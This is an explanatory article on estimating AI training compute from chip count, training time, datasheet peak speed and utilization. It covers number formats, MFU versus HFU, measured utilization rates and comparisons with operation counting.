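# The GPU-time method: estimating AI training compute from hardware and utilization

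## The formula, its origin and the hardware figures it needs

The GPU-time method estimates how much arithmetic went into training an AI model. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, the top speed of one chip, and the fraction of that speed the run probably reached. The name comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which make up most of the chips used and do many simple calculations at the same time. The method works the same way for Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and other AI chips.

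The method gives a model's training compute in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations in its training. A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The totals often have more than twenty digits, so the literature writes 8.1e21 for 8.1 × 10²¹. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse, especially since chip makers write "TFLOPS" for a trillion operations per second.

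Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, the fused multiply-add. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the research group's database of notable AI models, counts that instruction as two FLOP to match how manufacturers state chip speeds. Some papers and measuring tools count it as one, so anyone who copies their figures without converting them is off by a factor of two. An operation counts as one FLOP at any precision, whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers.

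Epoch AI's totals include a model's pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from bulk data, and the pretraining of any base model it was built on. They leave out trial runs before the final one. A reported GPU-hour count that covers a whole project, including failed attempts, will therefore overestimate the model's training compute.

Some developers publish their training compute, but many do not, so others have to estimate it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. It gave that capacity as electrical power for its whole fleet, which doesn't show how much went into any one model. Ownership records are not much help either, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

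Another method, operation counting, estimates compute from the model's design and training data. For a language model, the usual shortcut is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active for each token (a word fragment) and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, when the model computes its output, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which accounts for 2 of the 6. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, adds the other 4 because every layer needs two calculations of about that size, one for the corrections to its parameters and one for the error signal sent to the previous layer. Training a model with one billion parameters on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 6e21 FLOP.

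Operation counting needs N and D, or an architecture simple enough to add up layer by layer. Where those are missing, the hardware may still be known, and the GPU-time formula applies:

**training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × time (seconds) × peak speed of one chip (FLOP/s) × utilization**

Utilization is a plain fraction between 0 and 1. The seconds cancel and FLOP remain.

### From OpenAI's appendix to a procedure

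The method became widely known through OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Many papers did not report their training compute, so OpenAI had to estimate it. According to the methods appendix, it counted operations for most papers. For what it called a significant minority, it used the number of GPUs and the training time, assuming that GPUs ran at 33% of their theoretical speed and CPUs at 17%. Both percentages came from OpenAI's own experience, and it replaced them where it knew more about a particular run.

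One of OpenAI's examples is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. According to the AlexNet paper, training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card has a peak of 1.58e12 FLOP/s. At a utilization of 0.33, the total is 2 cards × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.58e12 FLOP/s × 0.33, or about 5e17 FLOP. OpenAI wrote this as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

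OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3 across the whole data set, and it warned that the GPU-time estimates could easily be off by a factor of 2 and occasionally more. It had also checked most of its figures with the researchers who trained the models. Estimates made from a published paper alone lack that check, so their errors are probably somewhat larger.

In 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues turned the appendix into a set of instructions, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The GPU-time part has three steps:

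1. Find in the paper the chip-time (for example, GPU-days), the type of chip and the number format.
2. Look up the chip's peak speed for that format in the manufacturer's datasheet.
3. Multiply, with a utilization of 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks.

Sevilla and colleagues said openly that they were uncertain about the best utilization rate.

The formula in the instructions multiplies by the "# of cores", where "cores" means chips. A V100, the NVIDIA data-centre GPU in the example that follows, has 5,120 small arithmetic units called CUDA cores, and the peak speed on its datasheet already includes all of them. Multiplying by the number of CUDA cores would therefore overestimate the compute by a factor of thousands.

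The example is Image GPT, an OpenAI model that applies language-modelling methods to image pixels. In its blog post, OpenAI reported that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, but did not mention the number format.

| Input | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-time | 2,500 V100-days × 86,400 s | 2.16e8 chip-seconds |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 125e12 FLOP/s | 2.7e22 FLOP |
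| Utilization | 0.3 | 8.1e21 FLOP |

The developer supplied only the figure of 2,500 V100-days, and Epoch AI assumed the rest. It assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company had trained a large model at a time when that format was in use, and it assumed the version of the V100 that is common in data centres. It chose a utilization rate of 0.3, the low end of its usual range, because few networks have a shape that lets the chip reach its full 125e12 FLOP/s.

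The assumption about the number format affects the estimate by far the most. Had OpenAI trained in 32-bit numbers, the correct peak would be 15.7e12 FLOP/s, and the same 2,500 days would give 1.0e21 FLOP, an eighth of the published estimate. Raising utilization from 0.3 to 0.4 would only increase the estimate to 1.1e22 FLOP.

### Chip-time

Chip-time is the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran. Some papers give the product, as OpenAI did for Image GPT, and others give the two numbers separately, such as 128 TPUs for two days, which makes 256 chip-days. Chip-time alone is a poor measure of compute because chips differ so much in speed. The peak speed of an H100, NVIDIA's 2022 data-centre GPU, is about 600 times that of one of AlexNet's graphics cards. This compares the H100's 16-bit speed with the only speed listed for the older card.

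The number of chips often changes during a long run, so the estimator has to calculate each stretch with a constant number separately and add up the results. Suppose a developer trains on 8,000 chips for 30 days and on 16,000 for the next 60. The total is 240,000 plus 960,000, or 1.2 million chip-days. Using the midpoint of 12,000 chips for all 90 days gives 1.08 million, which is 10% too low. If a cluster mixes chip types, the peak speed should be an average weighted by the number of chips of each type.

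When nobody has published the chip-time, estimators infer it, and the quality of the result drops quickly. For one OpenAI training run, Epoch AI studied a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, using its own analysis of satellite images and a third party's estimate. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, because training had likely begun in May and ended in September. The uncertainty in duration alone makes the highest compute estimate nearly twice the lowest, and any uncertainty about the number of chips widens the range further.

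Another way to infer compute is to scale up from a smaller run. OpenAI did this in 2018 for Google's neural translation system. The smaller run had used 96 GPUs for nine days. The production model trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data but made one pass over it instead of ten, which implies 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied the smaller run's compute by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. That multiplier is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so it adds more uncertainty to the estimate than the utilization rate does.

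### Choosing the peak speed

The peak speed on a datasheet is a theoretical maximum, which assumes that every core does useful work on every clock cycle. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA multiplies the number of cores by the clock frequency, then by two because each fused instruction performs a multiplication and an addition. The A100, the data-centre GPU that came after the V100, has 6,912 cores and runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second. Its peak is therefore 6,912 × 1.41e9 × 2 = 19.5e12 FLOP/s, which matches the figure in NVIDIA's whitepaper on the later Hopper chips.

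A modern chip has many peaks, though, because the peak depends on the number format and on whether the chip uses its tensor cores. A number can take up 32 bits (FP32), 16 bits (FP16 or BF16, which divide up the bits differently), 8 bits (FP8) or fewer, and a chip can usually process more of the shorter numbers per second. Tensor cores are circuits that only multiply small blocks of numbers, which is most of what a neural network needs. In 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 reaches 312e12 FLOP/s with its tensor cores. Without them, it reaches 78e12 for FP16 and 39e12 for BF16.

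Recent NVIDIA chips can also exploit sparsity, skipping half of the multiplications when two of every four parameters have been set to zero in a fixed pattern. This doubles the nominal speed, and NVIDIA's datasheets list the doubled figure with an asterisk. For the A100 it is 624e12 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's 2022 report treats the feature as relevant only to inference, the running of a finished model. A training estimate should use the dense (non-sparse) figure. The figures listed for a single chip can range from 19.5e12 to 624e12 FLOP/s, so reading the wrong row or missing the asterisk can change the estimate by up to a factor of 32.

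Tensor cores work at full speed only if the network meets certain conditions, such as having some dimensions that are multiples of 8, and the 2022 report says few networks are likely to meet them. It suggests either using the normal 16-bit peak or keeping the tensor-core peak and lowering the utilization. On an A100, the first correction divides the estimate by four, while the second reduces it by only a quarter if utilization is lowered from 0.4 to 0.3, as the report did for Image GPT. The tensor-core peak is the sensible choice for large commercial runs, since a company that spends millions on a run has good reason to design its model to suit the chip, but the choice is much less clear for a small academic project.

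The peak figure also depends on the version of the chip. NVIDIA sells most of its data-centre GPUs both as a card for a standard PCIe slot and as a module, called SXM, with faster links between chips and a larger power supply. In 2022 Epoch AI recommended assuming the SXM version for any model trained on a server cluster, but added that the choice was not crucial. This was reasonable for the V100, whose three versions have tensor-core peaks of 112e12, 125e12 and 130e12 in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2019), a spread of 16%. For the H100, the gap between SXM and PCIe is 31%.

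### When the format or the chip is unknown

Papers often leave out the number format, so the 2022 report offers rules of thumb. Before 2019 hardly anyone trained in 16 bits, so the estimator should assume FP32. According to the report, the PyTorch framework switched to 16-bit arithmetic automatically on chips that supported it from the middle of 2020. Large models from companies probably used the fastest format available, because companies employ engineers to make expensive runs efficient. For academic work, the report recommends assuming the default setting of whatever framework the researchers used, based on an informal survey of a few PhD students, most of whom had made no effort to optimize their training runs.

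These rules are plausible, but they are guesses about habits, and a wrong guess can throw the estimate off by a factor of four or eight. One example is *Med-BERT*, in which Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues (2020) adapted a well-known language model to hospital records and trained it on the diagnosis codes of 28 million patients to predict disease. The training took one week on one V100, so the chip-time is clear. But the researchers did not report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores. Epoch AI reckons that these missing details could change the answer by a factor of four, and therefore grades the estimate as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

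The V100 datasheet's figures give an even wider gap. At a utilization of 0.3, the estimate for Med-BERT's week of training (604,800 seconds) is 2.8e18 FLOP using the FP32 peak of 15.7e12 FLOP/s. Using the tensor-core peak of 125e12 FLOP/s raises it to 2.3e19 FLOP, eight times as much. Epoch AI may have been making a narrower comparison, such as 16-bit arithmetic with and without tensor cores, where the A100's figures differ by a factor of four. It may also have assumed lower utilization on the tensor cores.

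Sometimes even the chip is unknown. The developer's identity can help, since Google tends to use its own TPUs. Failing that, Epoch AI suggested in 2022 that estimators fill in the average peak speed of the hardware in papers from the same year, and it published a table based on 35 publications. The later rows are these:

| Year | Average FP32 peak (FLOP/s) | Average FP16 peak (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
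| 2016 | 6.83e12 | no data |
| 2017 | 5.82e12 | 1.87e13 |
| 2018 | 9.37e12 | 1.10e14 |
| 2019 | 6.79e13 | 4.20e14 |
| 2020 | 5.81e13 | 4.20e14 |
| 2021 | 6.47e13 | 3.66e14 |

The averages up to 2018 look reasonable, but the later ones need more caution. The FP32 average jumps sevenfold in 2019, to 67.9e12 FLOP/s, although the V100 reaches only 15.7e12 in that format and the A100, which arrived a year later, 19.5e12. The sample may include tensor-core figures or systems with several chips on one board. Using the 2019 average for a model trained on V100s in FP32 would give an estimate more than four times too high. Using the year's most common chip, which the report gives as another option, seems safer.

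### A datasheet trap

Even specialists can make mistakes when choosing a peak speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into GPU-hours and then into dollars using H800 peak speeds of 9.89e14 FLOP/s for 16-bit training and 1.513e15 for FP8. The H800 is a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. The FP8 figure is 1.53 times the 16-bit figure, but it should be double on this generation of chips.

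The mismatch arises because the tensor-core speeds printed for 16-bit and FP8 arithmetic in NVIDIA's H100 datasheet of February 2023 assume sparsity. According to a footnote, the speeds are half as high without it. The table gives both sets of speeds in units of 1e12 FLOP/s. It also includes figures from NVIDIA's product page for the NVL, a newer PCIe-based version of the H100.

| H100 version | 16-bit, printed | 16-bit, dense | FP8, printed | FP8, dense |
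|---|---|---|---|---|
| SXM | 1,979 | 989.5 | 3,958 | 1,979 |
| PCIe | 1,513 | 756.5 | 3,026 | 1,513 |
| NVL | 1,671 | 835.5 | 3,341 | 1,670.5 |

Denain and Wu's 16-bit figure is the dense value for the SXM module, but their FP8 figure is the dense value for the PCIe card. The PCIe card's 16-bit speed with sparsity is listed as the same number, so they could have arrived at it by mistake in two ways. One of their two figures is wrong whichever version of the H800 the developers had, because the SXM module has an FP8 peak of 1.979e15 and the PCIe card has a 16-bit peak of 7.565e14.

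The error has little effect on the study because FP8 applied to only one model, MiniMax-M2. If that model trained on SXM modules, the low peak makes its estimated GPU-hours and cost 31% too high. A GPU-time estimate multiplies by the peak, so the same error would make estimated training compute 24% too low.

Such errors are easy to make with the datasheet because its 16-bit rows omit the correct figure for the SXM version, 989. That number appears one row higher, as the sparse speed for TF32, a reduced-precision substitute for FP32. The Hopper whitepaper is no safer, because NVIDIA published it before the chip was final. Its preliminary dense 16-bit speeds are 1,000e12 for the SXM version and 800e12 for the PCIe card, and the second is 6% above the figure on the later datasheet. Checking that the dense FP8 peak is exactly twice the dense 16-bit peak for the same version of the H100 catches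 most of these mistakes.

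## The utilization rate: what it measures and which value to assume

Utilization is the hardest of the formula's four inputs to determine, because no datasheet lists it and many papers leave it out. Published values for large language-model runs range from about 8% to 62%, so a poor choice can distort an estimate almost as badly as choosing the wrong number format.

### Why chips run below their peak

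A chip can only compute as fast as its memory supplies numbers. The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989e12 FLOP/s but reads only about 3.3e12 bytes per second from memory, so it has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it reads to reach that peak. Large matrix multiplications can do this because they use each number many times. Steps that use each number once, such as adding two lists, leave the arithmetic units idle much of the time. Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, as Epoch AI noted in 2022.

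Communication between chips also lowers utilization. When a model is too large for one chip, developers spread it over many, which must exchange parameters and intermediate results over links much slower than their own memory. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes a program for training language models on gaming cards. On four RTX 4090 cards, a better way of copying data between the cards raised the training speed of a 14-billion-parameter model from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. Utilization rose by the same 81%, because the chips, the model and the number format stayed the same.

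Developers often give each group of chips its own layers of the model and pass the data from group to group. Later groups are idle until the first data reaches them, and earlier groups are idle at the end while later ones finish. Engineers call these idle periods pipeline bubbles. With eight groups and a batch cut into 32 portions, the simplest schedule takes 39 time slots, and each group is idle for seven of them, or 18% of the time.

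Utilization also depends on the shape of the matrices. GPUs divide matrices into tiles of fixed size and pad incomplete tiles with zeros, which the chip then multiplies like any other number. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) measured this waste at NVIDIA. For matrices at least 4,096 wide, with dimensions in multiples of 128, the padding added 2–3% to the work on average and about 9% at worst. For matrices narrower than 512, it could add more than 50%.

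Long runs also lose time to failures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes in unusual detail a run on 6,144 NVIDIA B300 GPUs. The job had to recover 103 times in 21.9 days. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step, and the chips then needed another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal efficiency. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that counted towards the final model. The rest was lost to failures, restarts and repeated work, except for 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else.

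Some utilization is also lost to mistakes. In one NVIDIA lab, Pedersen and colleagues found that someone had left a debugging option on in a 256-GPU run. Utilization rose 2.5-fold when the team removed it.

### MFU and HFU

The usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Google's 2022 paper on its language model PaLM popularized. It counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires:

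**MFU = (operations required per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)**

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) gives all the numbers needed to calculate a utilization rate. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 57.9e9 FLOP per token, and each GB200 GPU processes 18,812 tokens per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Each GPU therefore performs 1.09e15 FLOP/s, which is 43.6% of its peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s.

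Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) has the same denominator but counts every operation that the chips carry out for the model, including repeated ones:

**HFU = operations executed per second / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)**

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) and model FLOPs utilization (MFU) differ mainly because many developers recompute some or all of the forward pass to save memory. The backward pass uses the forward pass's intermediate results, which take a lot of memory to store, so these developers discard them and compute them again when they are needed. If the forward pass takes F operations, the backward pass takes 2F, so a normal training step takes 3F. Recomputing the whole forward pass raises the total to 4F, which makes HFU 4/3 of MFU. If developers recompute only a fraction r of the forward pass, the ratio of HFU to MFU is (3 + r)/3.

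Pedersen and colleagues examined a training run for an 8-billion-parameter video-generation model. Its MFU was 26%, while the chips' own counters suggested 34%. When they included the recomputed forward pass, the calculated figure rose to 33%.

MFU is the right choice for most GPU-time estimates because it gives the same quantity as 6ND. Using HFU makes the result up to a third too high, unless the aim is to count everything the chips executed. Anyone writing a legal definition of training compute has to specify which of these two quantities it refers to.

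Even two MFU figures may not be comparable, because developers count the required operations differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out the core of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares tokens with one another, and estimates that this is about 2% of the total. Hu includes it, and it makes up 22% of the total there. Without it, the 43.6% in the example above would be 33.9%.

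The operation count used to calculate MFU can also be wrong. One 288-GPU job at NVIDIA had a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the company's fleet. The training software had assumed that parts of the model were four times as wide as they really were. After Pedersen and colleagues corrected the formula, the MFU was 18%. A surprisingly high MFU for an unusual architecture therefore deserves some suspicion. A developer's MFU also adds little as an independent check on an operation count, because it is calculated from one.

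### What monitoring tools and hardware counters show

Monitoring tools such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi report "GPU utilization", the share of time in which the chip was running any program, however slowly. This figure has little to do with MFU. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, compared the two in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. When the chips processed one text at a time, MFU was around 1%, but GPU utilization on the NVIDIA cards was already 40–55%. With 128 texts at a time, MFU reached 28–44% and GPU utilization levelled off near 90%. On an AMD MI210, GPU utilization was 100% in every test. An estimator who finds "95% GPU utilization" in a paper should not put 0.95 into the formula.

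Hardware counters can give a better estimate of utilization. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. This requires no knowledge of the model, but it counts recomputation and padding, so the result is closer to HFU than to MFU. In tests with single matrix multiplications, it came within a few percentage points of the true figure. Across 608 real training jobs, it averaged 25.0% and the reported MFU averaged 25.1%, but for individual jobs the two differed by about six percentage points on average. Because outsiders rarely see these counters, the method is mainly useful to them as a check on what developers report.

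### The 2022 recommendation and its evidence

Epoch AI based its recommendation of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks on a mixed set of figures. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had run at about 25% and Google's GShard at 39%. A team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to maximize utilization had reached 43–52%. GSPMD, a system for spreading models over many chips, reportedly reached up to 62%, and Google had used it to train its dialogue model LaMDA at 56.5%. Some of the other evidence was opinion, such as a draft report on AI timelines in which Ajeya Cotra guessed 10% for developers who don't optimize hard and 25% for large projects that do. Language models got the lower value because they usually need many chips and therefore a lot of communication between them.

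The single-GPU tests behind the recommendation gave utilization rates of 30–75%. Hobbhahn ran them by training 13 image-recognition networks on a Tesla P100, an older NVIDIA card. The tool he used to count operations missed some and counted others several times, in one case 16 times. Two networks had measured rates below 4%, which he attributed to the same tool. He also assumed that the software had switched to 16-bit arithmetic automatically.

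These tests provide little evidence about utilization in large modern runs. A single card spends no time waiting for other chips, and the P100 has no tensor cores, so its peak is easier to approach. The upper limit is also slightly out of date. In 2022 Epoch AI thought utilization above 75% was very unlikely even on one GPU, but Schultheis and Alistarh report 81% on a single RTX 4090.

Epoch AI's database now treats 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, and its staff look at comparable models from the same period when a developer gives no figure. This range suits well-tuned runs, but ordinary ones often fall short. Pedersen and colleagues write that when NVIDIA reviewed a group of its own clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, although the company considers 35–50% healthy. Denain and Wu assumed only 15–35% for Chinese models trained on H800s because of that chip's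 slower memory and links.

### Measured values

The most useful test of how utilization depends on model size is *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026), which trained five Romanian language models on the same four H100s with the same data. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reached an MFU of only 12%, although it processed the most tokens per second. Each step involved so little arithmetic that fixed overhead, such as starting programs on the chip and synchronizing the four GPUs, took up most of the time. The three middle models reached 48–52%. The largest, with 6 billion parameters, reached 42%, probably because of memory and communication, though Rotaru did not measure the cause.

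The table lists this and other recent measurements. The peak is the one each source used as its denominator, per chip.

| Source and model | Chips | Format | Peak (FLOP/s) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, pretraining, steady | 6,144 B300 | BF16 | 2.25e15 | 21% |
| Same, including slow phases after restarts | 6,144 B300 | BF16 | 2.25e15 | 18% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, average of 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100 | various, measured as BF16 | 9.89e14 | 25% |
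| Rotaru, 160M parameters | 4 H100 | BF16 | 9.9e14 | 12% |
| Rotaru, 560M to 3.2B | 4 H100 | BF16 | 9.9e14 | 48–52% |
| Rotaru, 6B | 4 H100 | BF16 | 9.9e14 | 42% |
| Hu, 8B | 32 GB200 | BF16 | 2.5e15 | 44% |
| Hu, 8B, fastest version | 32 GB200 | mostly FP4 | 2.5e15 (BF16) | 88% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh, 7B | 4 L40S | BF16 | 3.62e14 | 38% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh, 7B | 4 RTX 4090 | BF16 | 1.65e14 | 69% |

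Beam's 21% utilization is low for a well-funded run on new hardware, probably in part because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, so the chips have to store and coordinate far more parameters than they compute with.

The number of chips isn't a reliable guide to utilization. In the sample of Pedersen and colleagues, jobs on 16 GPUs averaged 24% utilization, those on 1,024 averaged 35%, and those on 1,536 averaged 12%. The jobs trained different models for different users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but it shows that a large cluster doesn't guarantee careful tuning.

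Time lost to restarts also lowers the utilization rate to assume. Beam's 18% applies only to the time the chips spent on training steps, which was 77% of the 21.9 days that the 6,144 chips were in use. An estimate based only on the number of chips and the full 21.9 days therefore needs a rate of about 14%, which is 18% multiplied by 77%. Using the steady 21% instead would make the estimate 50% too high.

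### Why the denominator matters

Some chips can't reach their advertised peak even under ideal conditions. Schultheis and Alistarh ran a single very large matrix multiplication on an L40S, a professional NVIDIA card, and got about 270e12 FLOP/s, three quarters of the advertised 362e12. They suspect limits on heat or power. The 38% utilization in the table therefore corresponds to about half of the throughput they measured in this test. The RTX 4090 and the RTX 5060 Ti reached 103% and 108% of their official peaks in the same kind of test, which helps explain why gaming cards look so efficient.

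The H100 has a similar limit. Pedersen and colleagues found that power and heat management held its clock to an average of 1,352 MHz during a long matrix multiplication, while NVIDIA's peak figure assumes 1,830 MHz. At the lower speed, even a program that kept every tensor core busy all the time would reach only 74% of the peak.

The GPU-time method works whether the software or the datasheet is responsible for a low utilization rate, as long as the rate was calculated from the same peak used in the estimate. For an L40S, a peak of 362e12 FLOP/s with 38% utilization gives about the same result as 270e12 FLOP/s with 51%, but combining the peak from one pair with the utilization from the other gives a wrong result.

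Low-precision training makes mismatches more likely. Hu trained the 8-billion-parameter model with most of its arithmetic in FP4 but calculated utilization against the BF16 peak, to show the gain over 16-bit training. The fastest version reached 88% of the BF16 peak, but only about 22% of the chip's FP4 peak, which is four times higher. A faster version could exceed 100% of the BF16 peak. Multiplying the FP4 peak by the customary 40% would overestimate the compute of the fastest version by a factor of 1.8.

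A run that mixes formats needs a peak in between. Pedersen and colleagues use an average weighted by the work done in each format:

**effective peak = total operations / sum of (operations in each format / peak for that format)**

In the 7-billion-parameter model of Schultheis and Alistarh, for instance, each token takes 39.2e9 operations in FP8 and 3.9e9 in BF16. If FP8 is twice as fast, the effective peak is 43.1 / (39.2/2 + 3.9), or 1.83 times the BF16 peak. Using the full FP8 peak would overstate the effective peak by 9%.

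Faster formats also tend to lower utilization, because memory and communication don't speed up along with the arithmetic. On four RTX 4090s, that model's MFU fell from 69% in BF16 to 58% in FP8. In an NVIDIA run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs, engineers temporarily switched from a mix of FP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone. According to Pedersen and colleagues, operations per second stayed roughly the same, so MFU rose only because the peak in the denominator fell.

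### Later training phases and reinforcement learning

All these values come from pretraining or similar work. Later phases usually run less efficiently. Beam's midtraining, an intermediate phase that taught the model to handle longer texts, had a median MFU of 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with up to 512,000. Some of this drop may occur because Reflection's count leaves out attention operations, which grow with the length of the text.

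In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the time goes into producing the answers. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory while doing only about two operations with each parameter. Producing many answers at once lets the chip use each parameter several times per reading, but memory still limits the speed more than in pretraining. Chips may also have to wait for the slowest answers or for outside programs, such as software tests.

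In Beam's reinforcement learning, 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generated text for every GPU that updated the model, so generation took up about 80–84% of the GPUs in those two groups. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no MFU for this phase.

In their March 2026 study, Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 0.05–0.20 for reinforcement learning in the main text but 0.01–0.10 in the appendix. The geometric midpoints are 0.10 and 0.03, so estimates based on them differ by a factor of about three. Neither range is based on measurements, and the study doesn't explain why they differ. Until developers publish measured values, the safest course is to use the full range of 0.01–0.20, which makes the estimate for this phase very uncertain.

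### Choosing a range

If the developer has published an MFU, the estimator should use it with the peak throughput used to calculate it. Otherwise, the ranges below are a reasonable starting point. They are judgements based on the figures above, and several rely on a single study.

| Training run | Utilization | Peak to use |
|---|---|---|
| Large, well-tuned language model on A100s or H100s | 0.30–0.50 | dense 16-bit |
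| Same, on H800s | 0.15–0.35 | dense 16-bit |
| Large mixture-of-experts model on B300s | 0.15–0.30 | dense 16-bit |
| About 0.5 to 6 billion parameters on one H100 server | 0.40–0.50 | dense 16-bit |
| Fewer than about 200 million parameters | 0.05–0.20 | dense 16-bit |
| Mostly FP4, on GB200s | 0.60–0.90 | dense 16-bit |
| Midtraining on very long texts | 0.05–0.15 | dense 16-bit |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01–0.20 | dense 16-bit |

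For FP8 training, the estimator should use the FP8 peak, or the effective peak if the share of each format is known, and lower the utilization range by 10–30%. MFU fell by that much in most of Schultheis and Alistarh's multi-GPU tests. For untuned research code, 0.10–0.30 is more realistic than the range in the first row.

A run with several phases needs a separate calculation for each, because using one average utilization rate would greatly overestimate the compute used in the reinforcement learning phase. If the chip-time comes from calendar dates rather than logged training hours, the estimator should also multiply by the share of that time that was productive. For Beam, this share rose to 92% in the last 3.4 days, after Reflection had tuned its alerts, changed how often it saved its progress and improved its detection of hardware faults.

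## How accurate the result is, compared with counting operations

Nobody knows the exact number of operations in a large training run, so researchers test the GPU-time method by comparing it with operation counting. Counting has errors too, but they are usually small if the developer has published the inputs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), compared two counts for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B. The 6ND shortcut gave 3.8e25 FLOP, and a detailed count that included attention gave 4.06e25, about 7% more. The gap can be larger for other models. In Hu's 8-billion-parameter model, attention made up 22% of the operations.

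### Models estimated both ways

OpenAI's 2018 appendix gives both estimates for five models, in petaflop/s-days. The last column divides the counted operations by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the reported time.

| Model | Counting | GPU time | Larger ÷ smaller | Utilization implied by the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 | 31% |
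| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 | 30% |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 32% |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 63% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.41 | 23% |

For VGG, four cards running for 15 days at 5.1e12 FLOP/s each and 33% utilization give 0.10 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gives 0.12, but it seems to have rounded the total up before converting it.

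The DeepSpeech2 result is more suspect because OpenAI assumed 50% utilization for it and 33% for the other four. At 33%, the GPU-time estimate would be 0.16, about half the operation count. OpenAI may have known something about the run that justified the higher rate, but it gives no reason in the appendix. If it chose the rate after seeing the count, the agreement is only weak evidence that the GPU-time method is accurate.

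The two methods differ most for Neural Architecture Search, in which a program designed and trained 12,800 image-recognition networks. OpenAI's count assumes the same number of operations for each network, so it may be as uncertain as the GPU-time estimate.

In 2022 Epoch AI compared the two methods for a few more models and found differences of up to 1.7 times. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The average difference was 1.4 times with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the two estimates probably differed by a factor of two or more for some models. They also report an R² of 0.897 between the two sets of estimates, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because R² would be 1 even if one method always gave double the other.

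These comparisons probably make the GPU-time method look more accurate than it is in everyday use. They include only models whose developers published enough information to use both methods, and those developers are more likely to name the chip and the number format. They leave out models like Med-BERT, whose number format is unknown.

Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, which they say reduces the difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18. The mean is within that factor of each estimate, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. If the operation count is right and the GPU-time estimate is 40% too high, the mean is 18% too high. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead. The two means are nearly equal when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, but when they differ by a factor of ten, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate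 and the harmonic mean is 1.8 times.

### When agreement proves little

A developer's MFU already contains an operation count. Putting it into the GPU-time formula just brings that count back:

**chips × time × peak × (6N × tokens per second) / (chips × peak) = 6N × tokens per second × time = 6ND**

The number of chips and the peak speed cancel out. A developer could have both wrong and the result would still match the operation count exactly, as long as the same wrong figures were used to calculate the MFU.

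A false token count would also go unnoticed. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens at an MFU of 40% but reports only 5 trillion, the MFU calculated from the reported count is 20%. Both methods then give the same estimate, which is half the true compute. The only clue is the low MFU, but many accurately reported runs also have an MFU of 20%.

This is a problem for one of the JRC study's main proposals. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that regulators can compare them, but they define utilization as MFU. With that definition, regulators can use the comparison to find arithmetic mistakes and hours or tokens that cover different parts of the training, but not to detect whether a developer has misstated the model's size or data.

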